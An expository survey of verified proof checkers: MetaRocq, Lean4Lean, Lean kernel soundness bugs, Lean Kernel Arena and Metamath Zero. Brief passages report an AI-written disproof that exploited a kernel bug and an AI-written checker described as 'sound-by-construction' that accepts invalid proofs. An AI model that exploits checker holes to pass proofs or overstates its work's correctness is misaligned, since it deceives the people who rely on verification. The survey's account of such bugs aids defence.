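By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld in HOL4, with robots that run CakeML programs. To state what would happen if a robot acted differently, they used a world state with a hole where the robot's action goes. They had also designed the suggester–verifier program and proved part of its correctness. Their library for model polymorphism was unfinished, and so was Candle, whose logic the robots' proofs were to use.

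Two difficulties delayed them. The robot has to run the suggester, but CakeML did not yet have a verified operation for running code that a program receives as data, so they inserted the suggester's text into the robot's program. The harder problem was size. The suggester's proof needs copies of Botworld and the reflection apparatus inside inner HOL, and the 2015 tool was slow with that many definitions. In September 2016, Soares described the project as slow going and said that HOL itself needed further development.

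In 2017 Kumar estimated that a self-improving Botworld agent would take another four person-years, in addition to the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it would depend on. Kumar later told Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and better understood what the proof and a prototype agent would require, but had finished neither.

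The public repository *hol-reflection* contains the 2015 tool, including the automation for LCA, and builds on CakeML's repository. The Botworld formalisation is in a separate public repository, Botworld.HOL. Besides the code, the project mainly produced a draft report and talks at two meetings in 2017, one on beneficial AI and one on AI and theorem proving.

Some of the missing parts now exist. Candle has been complete since 2022, and its interactive loop runs new code with a verified operation, Eval. Abrahamsson's verified checker for stored HOL proofs does what the external reviewer found missing. The inner copy of the reflection apparatus is still the obstacle, because somebody would have to prove the iterable theorem inside inner HOL, not only about it. Amin proposes that self-modifying programs supply a proof with each modification. This would face the same difficulty if a modification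 could change the program's own proof checker and the proof had to show that the result is safe.

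## Rocq's type checker verified in Rocq

Each inference rule of HOL takes a bounded amount of work, so a kernel like Candle's always finishes checking a step. Rocq's kernel also has to run programs that occur inside proofs. Proving that it always terminates requires proving that all those programs terminate, and by Gödel's theorem Rocq cannot prove this about its own logic.

### Proofs as programs

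Rocq's logic is a dependent type theory, in which types can mention values. HOL has a type of lists but no type of lists of length 3. Rocq can have a type vec n for each number n, whose members are the lists of length n. A function that takes n and returns a list of n zeros has the type

Π n : nat. vec n,

which is the type of functions that take a natural number n and return a member of vec n.

Statements are also types, and the members of a statement are its proofs. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, so modus ponens is function application. A proof of "for all n, P n" is a function of type Π n : nat. P n. False is a type with no members. A user's tactics build such a program, called the proof object. The kernel is a type checker that accepts a term t as a proof of φ if t has type φ.

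Comparing types can require computation, because types can contain programs. The term refl 4 has type 4 = 4. It is also a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, because of the conversion rule:

if t has type A, and A and B are convertible, then t has type B.

Two terms are convertible, roughly, if they compute to the same result. To accept refl 4 as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel has to add 2 and 2. HOL Light would need a chain of inferences to prove the same equation. The conversion rule also gives Rocq users something like Boyer and Moore's metafunctions, because the kernel runs programs that occur in a statement.

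### Why every program must stop

Rocq's kernel accepts a recursive function only if it passes a test called the guard condition. Roughly, each recursive call must receive a smaller part of the original argument. For example, a function on lists may call itself on the tail of the list. Without this test, Rocq would allow the definition f(x) = f(x). Since f never returns, it could have type nat → False, and f(0) would be a proof of False.

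If the theory has strong normalisation, every well-typed term stops computing after finitely many steps, in whatever order one carries them out. The kernel can then always decide whether two terms are convertible by computing both and comparing the results. But strong normalisation also implies consistency:

1. Suppose t is a proof of False that uses no assumptions.
2. By strong normalisation, t computes to a term t′ that cannot compute any further.
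3. Computing does not change a term's type, so t′ is also a proof of False.
4. A finished term in a data type must begin with one of the type's constructors, as a number begins with 0 or "successor". False has no constructors, so t′ cannot exist.

Rocq can prove the facts behind steps 3 and 4 for most of its theory. If it could also prove strong normalisation, it would prove its own consistency.

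Rocq's types belong to an infinite series of universes, Type₀, Type₁ and so on, each a member of the next, because a universe that contained itself would allow programs that never stop. Sozeau (2021) explains in *Touring the MetaCoq Project* that a consistency proof for the version with n universes has to be carried out in a stronger version, with n + 1.

### Barras's small-scale version

In *Coq in Coq*, Barras and Werner used Rocq, then called Coq, to verify a type checker for the Calculus of Constructions. This calculus, the core of Rocq's theory, has dependent functions but no built-in data types, definitions or infinite hierarchy of universes.

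The main theorem is that for any term and type, either the term has that type or it doesn't. In Rocq, a proof of such a theorem is a program that determines which is the case. Rocq's extraction tool removes the purely logical parts of the program and translates the rest into OCaml, leaving a function that returns true or false.

The proof relies on strong normalisation. Barras and Werner mainly wanted to test whether verifying a checker was feasible, so they first took normalisation as an axiom. Later they proved it in Rocq for the Calculus of Constructions, which is weak enough to allow this. They believed theirs was the first formal proof of this result. The normalisation proof assigns each type a set of terms that all stop computing, then shows that every term belongs to the set for its type. The hardest cases were functions from types to types, which need a function from sets to sets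 instead of a set.

Barras and Werner built a small proof checker, Coc, around the extracted program and tested it on Newman's lemma, a standard theorem about when different orders of computation give the same result. Coc had no way to define constants, so they replaced each definition with two axioms, one introducing the constant and one for unfolding it. Coc checked the proof four times as fast as Coq, even excluding Coq's parsing time.

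They still needed definitions, universes, data types and a verified extraction tool to bootstrap Coq in this way, and expected data types to be the hardest. According to Sozeau, Barras later covered a much larger fragment with universes, and proved its normalisation and its consistency relative to a set theory with inaccessible cardinals.

### One critical bug a year

Sozeau wrote in 2021 that nobody had found an inconsistency in the rules Rocq implements in 30 years, although a new axiom, univalence, had recently broken an assumption behind the guard condition. But the kernel code that implements these rules had averaged one critical bug a year, according to Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) in *Coq Coq Correct!*. One of these bugs was a missing substitution in the code for case distinctions, which could lead to a proof of False. They thought that users were very unlikely to run into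 such bugs by accident, but that a malicious developer could use one to fake a proof.

Rocq's kernel has about 20,000 lines of OCaml and another 10,000 of C for fast computation, compared with 400 lines for HOL Light's kernel. Sozeau attributes most of the bugs to programming errors and unforeseen interactions between features. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) still reports about one bug a year, so the rate does not seem to have fallen.

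### PCUIC, the formal copy

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to verify a realistic version of this kernel in Rocq. It grew out of a 2014 library by Gregory Malecha that represents Rocq's terms as data. The inner logic is called PCUIC, the Polymorphic Cumulative Calculus of Inductive Constructions. Its typing rules define a relation Σ; Γ ⊢ t : T, meaning that t has type T given the definitions in Σ and the local variables in Γ. The rule for applying a function is

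if Σ; Γ ⊢ t : Π x : A. B and Σ; Γ ⊢ u : A, then Σ; Γ ⊢ t u : B[u/x],

where B[u/x] is B with u in place of x. If zeros has type Π n : nat. vec n, for example, then zeros 3 has type vec 3.

Nobody had written down Rocq's whole type theory before. Tabareau and colleagues describe Rocq's reference manual as partial and only semi-formal, and they had to work out the rules for some features of data types from the OCaml code.

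The treatment of universes illustrates how the formal rules differ from the code that implements them. Users usually write Type without a number, and Rocq collects constraints such as u < v. PCUIC defines the constraints as consistent if some assignment of whole numbers to the universes satisfies them all. This definition is simple but gives no procedure for finding the numbers. The checker builds a graph in which an arrow of weight n from x to y means x + n ≤ y. A loop with positive total weight would make some universe larger than itself. The team proved that if there is no such loop, the lengths of the longest paths from the lowest universe to the others give a valid assignment. Their method for finding longest paths is slow, but a faster one could replace it without affecting the rest of the proof.

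### Confluence, type preservation and principal types

A theory is confluent if, whenever a term computes to two different terms, both can compute to the same term. For example, applying the function first turns (λx. x + x) (2 + 3) into (2 + 3) + (2 + 3), while adding first turns it into (λx. x + x) 5. Both results then compute to 5 + 5.

The proof follows a method due to William Tait and Per Martin-Löf. It defines a larger kind of step, which can carry out any number of the computations visible in a term at once. Carrying out all of them turns a term t into a term ρ(t), which is 5 + 5 in the example. After any larger step from t, a second one leads to ρ(t), so the results of any two larger steps from t can reach the same term.

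Local definitions complicated this. In "let x := 2 + 3 in b", a step can replace x with its definition inside b at any time, and by then the definition may have changed to 5. The team therefore had to let the larger steps act on the list of local variables as well as on the term.

Type preservation, also called subject reduction, means that a term keeps its type when it computes. The important case is (λx : A. b) u, which computes to b with u in place of x. The function has a type Π x : A. B, but the conversion rule may have replaced this with Π x : A′. B′, so that u has type A′ and not A. The substitution is legitimate only if A and A′ are convertible. The proof thus needs the injectivity of Π:

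if Π x : A. B and Π x : A′. B′ are convertible, then A and A′ are convertible, and so are B and B′.

In PCUIC, the injectivity of Π types follows from confluence. If Π x : A. B and Π x : A′. B′ are convertible, they compute to a common term, apart from differences between universes. Computing inside a Π type can change A and B but cannot remove the Π, so the common term has the form Π x : C. D, where A and A′ both compute to C, and B and B′ both compute to D.

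A term can have more than one type. For example, nat belongs to Type₀ and to every higher universe. The team's third result is that every typable term has a smallest type, called its principal type, so a checker can compute that type and compare it with the one the user claims.

Type preservation fails in Rocq for coinductive types, which contain infinite objects such as streams. Sozeau and colleagues explain that when Eduardo Giménez added these types in the 1990s, his design could provide either type preservation or decidable type checking, but not both. According to Gitpedia's copy of the project's documentation, MetaRocq's theorem excludes the computation step that causes this failure.

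### The checker

The central function, infer, takes a term and returns either an error or a type, along with a proof that the term has this type. The checker is therefore faithful by construction. For an application t u, it works as follows:

1. Infer the type of t.
2. Compute this type until it has the form Π x : A. B, and return an error if it never does.
3. Infer the type of u and test whether it is convertible to A or smaller than A.
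4. Return B[u/x].

The conversion test in step 3 evaluates both terms only far enough to see their outermost form, without unfolding definitions. If the forms match, it compares the parts. If they don't, it unfolds a definition that is blocking further evaluation and tries again. When the same slow function appears on both sides with the same arguments, the test can succeed without running it.

Rocq requires a termination proof for every function, including infer, and the proof for infer relies on strong normalisation. The team assumes as an axiom that every well-typed PCUIC term is accessible. A term is accessible if every term it computes to in one step is accessible, so a term that cannot compute is accessible. A function on an accessible term may therefore call itself on any term that its argument computes to. The checker also has to look inside terms, so the termination proof uses an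 order that combines computation steps with positions in a term.

If some well-typed term could compute forever, the axiom would be false. Anything would then be provable from it, making the theorem about infer worthless. Sozeau and colleagues reply that Rocq's theory would then have a much more serious problem than a faulty checker. They describe their work as a move from a trusted code base to a "trusted theory base", which by 2025 consisted of about 1,000 lines of definitions plus the assumptions. Rocq's existing kernel also checked the team's proofs, so, as with HOL4 and Candle, a bug there could have let a false theorem through.

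### From the 2020 version to the journal version

The 2020 paper assumed several ordinary results that the team had not yet finished proving. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, *Journal of the ACM*, 2024) removed these assumptions.

| | 2020 version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only well-typed terms | Proved | Proved |
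| The checker accepts every well-typed term | Not proved | Proved |
| Confluence | Proved | Proved |
| Type preservation and principal types | Assumed | Proved, with the exception for coinductive types |
| Strong normalisation | Assumed | Assumed |
| The guard condition | Assumed to exist and behave well | Assumed to exist and behave well |
| Modules, template polymorphism and η-conversion | Left out | Left out |

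The second row, the completeness of the checker, is hard to prove because the conversion rule can apply anywhere in a typing derivation, whereas an algorithm must apply it at definite points. *Complete Bidirectional Typing for the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2021) fixes these points by splitting the typing relation into inference, which produces a type for a given term, and checking, which compares a term with a given type. An intermediate form infers a type that must have a certain shape, such as a Π. Lennon-Bertrand proved in MetaCoq that the new rules can type everything that the old ones can.

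An incomplete checker is safe, but the completeness proof was still useful. While working on the verification, the team found that Coq's official checker was incomplete, and the developers fixed this in Coq 8.14.

According to MetaRocq's *Releases* page, the journal version also includes a consistency proof that depends on the normalisation axiom. The argument is essentially the one about t and t′ above. The project also has a 6,000-line component with a formalisation of Löb's theorem. Its team includes Jason Gross of MIRI.

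### What the verified checker still lacks

Strong normalisation depends on the guard condition, but MetaRocq does not define that condition. It assumes that there is some test for recursive functions and that a function which passes still passes after computation or substitution. The real test is intricate. Consider this definition, in which div(m, n) is m divided by n + 1, rounded up:

div(0, n) = 0, and div(k + 1, n) = 1 + div(k − n, n).

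The recursive call receives k − n, which is not visibly a part of k + 1. Rocq accepts the definition because it unfolds the definition of subtraction and finds that the result is always k or a part of k. The faithfulness theorem holds for any test that behaves as assumed, even one that accepts a function that loops forever, and only the normalisation axiom rules out such a test.

*Coq Coq Codet!* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2019) describes a long-term plan to assume normalisation only for a simpler calculus, in which each data type has a fixed recursion scheme. In 2025 four members of the group were writing the guard test in Rocq and working on a justification for it.

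The 2020 checker did not support modules, which let users group definitions and reuse them with different parameters, or template polymorphism, which lets one definition of a data type, such as lists, serve in several universes. It therefore could not check large parts of the standard library or its own formalisation. It could check proofs from a library for homotopy type theory, taking 0.015 seconds on average, compared with 0.002 for Coq's kernel. Sozeau and colleagues attributed the slower speed partly to an inefficient way of looking up definitions. *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker* (2025) points out that MetaRocq is also limited by its fixed strategy for unfolding definitions and by not sharing results, which means it may compute the same expression repeatedly.

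The checker therefore cannot yet replace Rocq's kernel, unlike Candle's kernel, which is part of a working prover. Tabareau and colleagues list universe checking, η-conversion and proof irrelevance (treating all proofs of a statement as equal) among the features in progress. The project is updated for new versions of Rocq, and Rocq (2025) lists a November release for Rocq 9.0.

### Erasing proofs

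A program in Rocq often carries proofs that it does not need when it runs. For example, a function that returns the predecessor of n may take a proof that n is not 0 as a second argument. Extraction removes such arguments, and the checker must be extracted to become an OCaml program. When the team first extracted the checker, Coq's extraction tool produced OCaml code that did not type-check, partly because of a bug.

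MetaRocq therefore includes a verified erasure function, which replaces every type and proof with a dummy value, □, and leaves an untyped program. Applying □ to anything gives □. A program can make a case distinction on a proof, but when the result is data, Rocq allows this only if the statement has at most one constructor and all of that constructor's arguments are proofs. The erased program can then take the single branch without looking at the proof.

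One would like to prove that erasing a program and then running it gives the same result as running it and then erasing the result. This is false in general, as the following program shows:

(λX : Type. (1, λx : X. x)) Type.

Before the program runs, X could be any type, so λx. x might be a function on data, and erasure keeps it. Running the program replaces X with Type, which makes λx. x a function from types to types, and erasure removes it. Erasing the program and then running it gives (1, λx. x), but running it first and then erasing the result gives (1, □).

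Sozeau and colleagues, following earlier work by Pierre Letouzey, solved this with a relation that permits replacing types and proofs with □ but does not require it. They proved that if a program evaluates to v, its erased version evaluates to something that v can erase to. If the result is a number, it contains nothing to erase, so both versions give the same number.

Later work compiles the erased program to machine code. CertiCoq, a compiler verified in Rocq, translates it to C, which CompCert can compile. The MetaRocq team has also verified a translation to Malfunction, an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler, though the rest of that compiler and its runtime remain in the trusted base. For the finished project, the team envisions commands that would make MetaRocq check and compile infer itself. Since infer contains the proof of its own correctness, this would resemble Kumar's proposal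 to replay Candle's correctness proof in Candle.

### What a checker can do without normalisation

Tabareau and colleagues say that MetaRocq uses the normalisation axiom only to show that the conversion test terminates. Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What Does It Take to Certify a Conversion Checker?*, separates three guarantees: the terms are convertible if the checker answers yes, they are not if it answers no, and it always answers. The first needs only injectivity of type constructors and the fact that types built with different constructors, such as a Π type and nat, are never convertible. The second also needs injectivity for terms. For example, if t + 1 and t′ + 1 are convertible, t and t′ must be too. Only the third needs normalisation.

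Injectivity does not imply consistency, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent a system from proving injectivity about itself. A checker that gave up after a fixed number of steps would always terminate, and its yes answers could be proved correct without the axiom. This would be enough for deciding whether to believe a proof that the checker has accepted.

Lennon-Bertrand formalised the analysis in Rocq for a small type theory with functions, pairs, numbers and one universe. The development verifies two conversion tests. One of them, like Rocq's, does not keep track of types. MetaRocq's definition of the checker still uses the axiom.

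For small theories, researchers can also prove normalisation itself. *A Graded Modal Dependent Type Theory with Erasure, Formalized* (2026) proves it in the prover Agda for a theory with its own form of erasure, and the proof also shows that convertibility in that theory is decidable.

MetaRocq's proof of injectivity does not extend to theories with η-conversion, because it relies on confluence, which η destroys. By the η rule, λx. f x is convertible to f. Take

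λx : A. (λy : B. y) x.

In λx : A. (λy : B. y) x, applying the inner function to x gives λx : A. x, while the η rule gives λy : B. y. If A and B are not convertible, these two results cannot reduce to a common term. The original term is then ill typed, but MetaRocq's confluence theorem covers ill-typed terms too.

*Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues, 2026) proves injectivity in the presence of η without using confluence or normalisation. Earlier proofs for such theories relied on computing each type to its final form, which is impossible if the computation may never end. The new proof uses finite pieces of information about a type, such as "this is a Π type whose first part is a universe". Each piece determines a condition on terms, and together these conditions replace the final form. The argument needs little more than ordinary induction on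 the natural numbers.

The method works even for an inconsistent theory whose universe contains itself and in which some programs never stop. Carneiro and colleagues checked versions of the proof in Agda, Lean and Rocq, with different features in each. They expect the method to extend to the full theories of MetaRocq and Lean4Lean, but have not done this yet. Such a method is needed even more for Lean than for Rocq, because Lean's type theory is not strongly normalising.

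## Lean's type checker verified in Lean

Like Rocq, Lean has a dependent type theory as its logic and a type checker as its kernel, which runs the programs inside proofs. Mario Carneiro first wrote Lean4Lean, a complete version of this kernel in Lean, and is now proving in Lean that it follows the logic's rules. The MetaRocq team instead began with theorems, and its checker still cannot handle all of Rocq.

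Much depends on Lean's kernel. It is the last check on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which takes up 5.9 GB when exported. According to the Lean project, more than 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on Lean by June 2026, and its editor extension had over 250,000 installations. The kernel is also the last check on many long AI-written proofs, such as the model Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose "vast size" Trail of Bits mentions. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares Lean proof checkers, now includes a 1.5 GB proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations in its tests.

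### A kernel in its own language

Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote most of the system in Lean but kept the kernel in C++ and added features to it for speed, including fast arithmetic and direct support for nested data types. These additions introduced some soundness bugs, and the old external checkers stopped working. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) calls this a cautionary tale. He thinks testing helps less with soundness bugs because they tend to occur in cases the developer never considered, so he relies on reimplementation and formal verification.

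In the version published in 2026, Lean4Lean checks Mathlib and the libraries it depends on in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the C++ kernel. On two smaller libraries it is 21% and 40% slower.

Lean4Lean performs the same steps as the official C++ kernel in the same order. Most of the oddities Carneiro found while verifying it are therefore in the official kernel too, and a proof about Lean4Lean is also evidence about that kernel. But the similarity also makes Lean4Lean a poor independent check. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's entry in Lean's package index, describes it as "not really an independent implementation", and the Collatz affair confirmed this.

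Lean accepts a function for use in proofs only if it terminates. MetaRocq's checker meets the corresponding requirement by assuming strong normalisation, but that assumption would be false for Lean. Carneiro instead gives the checker "fuel", a limit of 1,000 on certain nested recursive calls. If the fuel runs out, the checker reports an error and accepts nothing. The limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

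### Proofs that count as equal

Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as the same object. This rule is called definitional proof irrelevance:

if p is a proposition, and h and h′ are both proofs of p, then h ≡ h′.

The symbol ≡ denotes Lean's version of convertibility. The rule is convenient because, for example, if numbers below 10 are packaged with proofs that they are below 10, two packages with the same number are equal whichever proofs they contain.

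But the rule makes type checking undecidable. Carneiro (2025) traces the problem to its interaction with another feature, which lets programs compute with certain proofs. Let M be any program, and let f search for the step at which M halts:

f(n, h) = 0 if M has halted by step n, and otherwise f(n + 1, h′).

Here h is a proof that the search from n eventually ends, and h′ is the part of h that concerns n + 1. Even if h is only assumed, proof irrelevance makes it equal to a proof assembled from its own parts, so the definition of f can always unfold once more. With h assumed, f(0, h) ≡ 0 therefore holds exactly when M halts. A checker that always correctly decided whether such equalities hold would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

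Lean's kernel gives the wrong answer in some of these cases. In one group of Arena tests, the official kernel accepts a = b and b = c but rejects a = c. The user then has to supply the intermediate step, but the wrong rejection cannot make a false statement provable.

Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found that computation can also go on forever. In Carneiro's version of their example, True′ is the statement that every proposition implies itself, W is True′ → True′, and id is the function that returns its argument.

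1. By one of Lean's axioms, equivalent propositions are equal. So a proof a of any proposition A yields a proof that W = A, since both are true.
2. Let om A a be the function λz. z W id z, converted from type W to type A by this equation. Then om is a proof of True′.
3. Consider the term om W id om. Here A is W, so the conversion goes from W to W. By proof irrelevance the kernel can replace the proof of W = W with the trivial one and drop the conversion.
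4. This leaves (λz. z W id z) om, which computes to om W id om, the term in step 3.

The looping term is a proof of a true statement, so it does not lead to a contradiction. Carneiro also gives an equation between ordinary numbers that sends the kernel's comparison into the same loop.

### Soundness from set theory

Carneiro's master's thesis (2019) argues that Lean is consistent using a model in set theory, because without normalisation one cannot prove this by reducing a supposed proof of False to its final form. In the model, types denote sets. A true proposition denotes a set with one element and a false one denotes the empty set, so two proofs of the same proposition always denote the same element.

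Lean has an infinite series of universes, and modeling each one requires a set large enough to be closed under the ways of building types. Strongly inaccessible cardinals provide such sets. The thesis shows that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with the axioms "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals", one for each n. Any single proof needs only finitely many of these axioms, because it can mention only finitely many universes. The assumption is not excessive, because for each n Lean can construct a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals.

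This soundness proof exists only on paper. It also does not directly apply to Lean 4, which added built-in nested data types and a new equality rule for records to the theory. Sebastian Ullrich's doctoral thesis covers some of these changes. Carneiro plans to formalise the soundness proof in Lean, assuming the large cardinals exist.

### What is proved about the rules

Lean4Lean's formal theory has only six kinds of expression: variables, universes, constants, applications, λ-terms and Π types. A single relation with thirteen rules covers both typing and equality. The judgment Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : A means that e and e′ are equal members of type A, given the variables in Γ, so Γ ⊢ e ≡ e : A means that e has type A.

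MetaRocq can define convertibility without mentioning types, which simplifies its proofs considerably. Lean's definition has to mention types, because two proofs h and h′ can be equated only if they are known to prove the same proposition.

Carneiro has proved the basic properties of this relation. For example, adding unused variables to Γ does no harm, one can substitute a term for a variable of the same type, and the type of a well-typed term is itself well formed. Three further properties are conjectures:

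- Unique typing: if e has types A and B, then A ≡ B.
- Definitional inversion: if two Π types are equal, so are their parts; equal universes have equal levels; and no universe equals a Π type.
- Strengthening: if two terms are equal given some variables that neither of them mentions, they are equal without those variables.

Carneiro found a mistake in the 2019 thesis's proof of unique typing and definitional inversion. The proof sorted typing derivations into numbered levels to avoid a circular argument. It required that substituting a term from level j into a derivation at level i give a result at level max(i, j), but the result can be as high as i + j. Carneiro still believes both properties hold. The mistake does not affect the soundness of Lean's logic, because the model can be constructed without unique typing. However, the checker's correctness proof needs both properties in some form.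 The 2026 method for proving injectivity without normalisation may eventually be used to prove them.

### From the rules to the program

The kernel uses its own data type, which has twelve kinds of expression instead of those six. The twelve include local definitions, number literals and projections, which extract a component of a record. Carneiro defined a translation relation between the two representations. For instance, a local definition becomes the expression with the definition substituted in, and the literal 3 becomes "successor of successor of successor of 0".

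The verification centres on four functions that call one another. Two of them compute an expression until its outermost form is visible, one infers types, and one compares expressions. For the comparison function, the theorem is roughly:

if s and t translate to well-typed terms s′ and t′, and the function returns true, then s′ ≡ t′.

The theorem does not cover the answer "false" or an error, so neither undecidability nor the fuel limit prevents its proof. Gödel's theorem doesn't either, because the claim is only that the program follows the rules.

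By the 2026 paper, Carneiro had proved all four specifications, apart from these gaps:

- Inductive types (Lean's data types) and projections. The checker handles them, but the formal theory does not yet specify which equations a data type should add.
- Unique typing and the injectivity of type constructors, on which the proofs rely.
- An experimental algorithm for comparing universe levels.
- The function that adds a new definition or theorem to the environment, the collection of everything accepted so far.

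Carneiro considers the last gap the most significant, because a kernel is unusable without that function. The theorem therefore covers type checking in a fixed environment, not a whole session in which one theorem builds on another. The repository still has the conjectures in a separate file, beside a folder of experimental attempts to prove them.

Each Lean data type comes with a recursor, a constant that expresses recursion over that type, so Lean does not need Rocq's guard condition, which MetaRocq leaves undefined. The difficulty lies instead in the code that generates recursors, which includes the code responsible for the false Collatz disproof. Lean4Lean's copy of that code was unverified.

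### A bug found by failing to prove a theorem

The verification uncovered a soundness bug in the part it covered. To simplify (λx. c) e to c, the kernel must check that c does not mention x. Searching c each time would be slow, so each expression stores a 64-bit summary, and 20 of those bits record how far its variables reach outside it.

Twenty bits can store numbers up to about a million. Lean's code checked for overflow, but when one occurred, it printed an error message and continued with the default value, 0. This was the worst possible value because 0 means that the expression has no outside variables.

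Carneiro noticed the problem because he could not prove that the summary is correct, and he worked backwards to a contradiction. The contradiction uses the similar summary for universe levels. Applying max(0, ·) to a level u any number of times gives a level equal to u. After 2²⁴ applications, about 17 million, the summary overflows and the kernel treats the expression as containing no variable. One can then derive that the expression is the same for any two levels u and v, and therefore that universe 0 equals universe 1.

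The developers moved the overflow check to C++, where an overflow crashes the program instead of letting it continue with the wrong value. They also hid the definition of the summary from proofs, which Carneiro says "at most masks the issue". Lean4Lean's proof still assumes that the stored number is always correct. This is false in Lean's logic, where one can prove that the number is always below 2²⁰. The official kernel now crashes before it reaches a counterexample, but Lean's logic cannot express this. Strictly speaking, the correctness theorem is therefore not a guarantee until Carneiro removes the assumption, but the proof is still useful for finding bugs such as this one.

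### The bugs of summer 2026

The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), published on 10 August, list twelve changes to harden the kernel. Five of them fix soundness problems, including the one behind the Collatz disproof and the one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of these problems do not affect users of comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The other two, including the Collatz bug, affect comparator users unless they also run an external checker such as nanoda.

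The other concerned universe levels that turn out to mean Prop, the universe of propositions, without looking like it. Mistakes about Prop are particularly dangerous in Lean. If a type with two members, yes and no, is a proposition, then yes ≡ no by proof irrelevance. If it is ordinary data, a function can send yes to 0 and no to 1. A kernel that treated the same type both ways would accept a proof of 0 = 1.

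AI systems probably account for some of these discoveries. Only a week before the kernel bug came to light, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug that the Collatz file exploited. In the postmortem that skybrian excerpts, Kumar calls the timing a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggests that models have become good enough to find such bugs. Either way, a capable model writing a long proof may find a hole in the checker as well as make honest mistakes.

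### Thirty-six checkers

In late November 2026 the Arena listed 36 entries, in languages ranging from Rust and Haskell to COBOL, TeX and x86 assembly. Each is tested on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases in which either answer is acceptable. Fifteen entries rejected every invalid proof. Independent checking also now takes little computing time. The fastest entry, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in about a minute of computing time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

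| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Time for Mathlib (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 | 150 | 1.1 |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16.0 |
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 |

According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, Lean4Lean fails to accept seven valid proofs, including the one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Lean4Lean now rejects an invalid proof that, like the Collatz disproof, uses a nested data type with an unused parameter.

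An additional checker helps only if it does not share the others' bugs, and the 36 entries are less independent than they look. Several are variants of one another, and some checkers begin as copies. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, for example, describes Sonanoda as a fork of nanoda. Not every entry is reliable, either. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker written by the AI agent Claude Code as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but that checker accepts two of the invalid proofs.

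Comparing checkers also improves the good ones. Breitner (2026) reported in *Lean Kernel Arena* that writing the tests had already uncovered problems in both Lean4Lean and nanoda. He also found little to use as a specification except the official kernel, with all its quirks. When checkers disagree about a corner case, it can therefore be unclear which one is wrong. A finished version of Carneiro's formal theory would help with such cases, even for people who never run Lean4Lean.

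### What checkers cannot catch

If Lean's type theory were inconsistent, every correct checker would accept a proof of a contradiction. Only a soundness proof, which assumes the existence of large cardinals, addresses that risk.

A more common problem is a true theorem that does not mean what it seems to. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that involves no kernel bug. The first line makes + mean multiplication on natural numbers. The second proves "1 + 0 = 0", which is now the true statement that 1 times 0 is 0. Lean builds the file without errors, its official rechecking tool finds no problems, and the command for displaying a theorem prints 1 + 0 = 0.

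Comparator guards against this trick. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool checks that the submitted theorem matches it, uses only permitted axioms (normally Lean's three standard ones) and passes the kernel. It can also run nanoda. The person can leave a definition for the solver to fill in, but the tool then checks its type, not its value. In an example from Reservoir, the solver must supply a number called "large" and prove that it exceeds 37, so 38 passes.

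External checkers read an exported version of the user's Lean file. This version is hard for people to read. The export of the theorem n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 and everything it depends on is 572 lines long. The exporter and the code that reads its output are therefore also part of the trusted base.

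## Minimal checkers and verification down to hardware

If a bug lets a prover derive a contradiction, the prover will also accept a proof that it has no bugs. For example, someone could have used the bug behind the false Collatz disproof to make Lean accept a proof that Lean4Lean is faithful, although Lean4Lean had the same bug. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Carneiro compares a checker's proof about itself to a suspect's claim to be telling the truth.

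Such a proof is still worth having. Someone who honestly tries to prove a faulty checker correct will usually get stuck at the faulty line, as Carneiro did with Lean's 20-bit summary. The proof succeeds only if the bug also affects the proof or the author exploits it. A person reading the checker's code also makes different mistakes from a program checking a proof about that code, so Carneiro argues that the two together are more convincing than either alone.

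Even when a prover verifies itself, a person still has to read some part of the system, and the longer that part is, the more they will miss. One answer to the circularity of self-verification is to make the checker very small. Another is to check its correctness proof with unrelated provers. The designers can also prove that the checker's machine code is correct, so that they don't have to trust a compiler. Carneiro's Metamath Zero is an attempt to do all three.

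Translators reduce the number of proofs needed for unrelated provers to verify one another. A translator that turns prover A's proofs into prover B's also turns A's proof about itself into B's proof about A. Translators can be chained, so ten provers need only ten proofs and enough translators to connect them, instead of the hundred proofs needed if each verified all ten separately. Carneiro wrote translators from the older system Metamath to Metamath Zero, and from there to Lean and the OpenTheory format. As a test, Carneiro used them to prove Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers in Lean, relying mostly on Metamath's number theory. Lean checks the result, so nobody has to trust the translator, but somebody has to confirm that the translated statement still means the same thing.

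### What Metamath leaves unchecked

The first rule in Carneiro's (2019) talk *x86 verification from scratch* is "Don't try to formalize anything that wasn't designed to be formalized." Carneiro lists C, Lean, Coq, HOL Light and Metamath among the things not designed for it.

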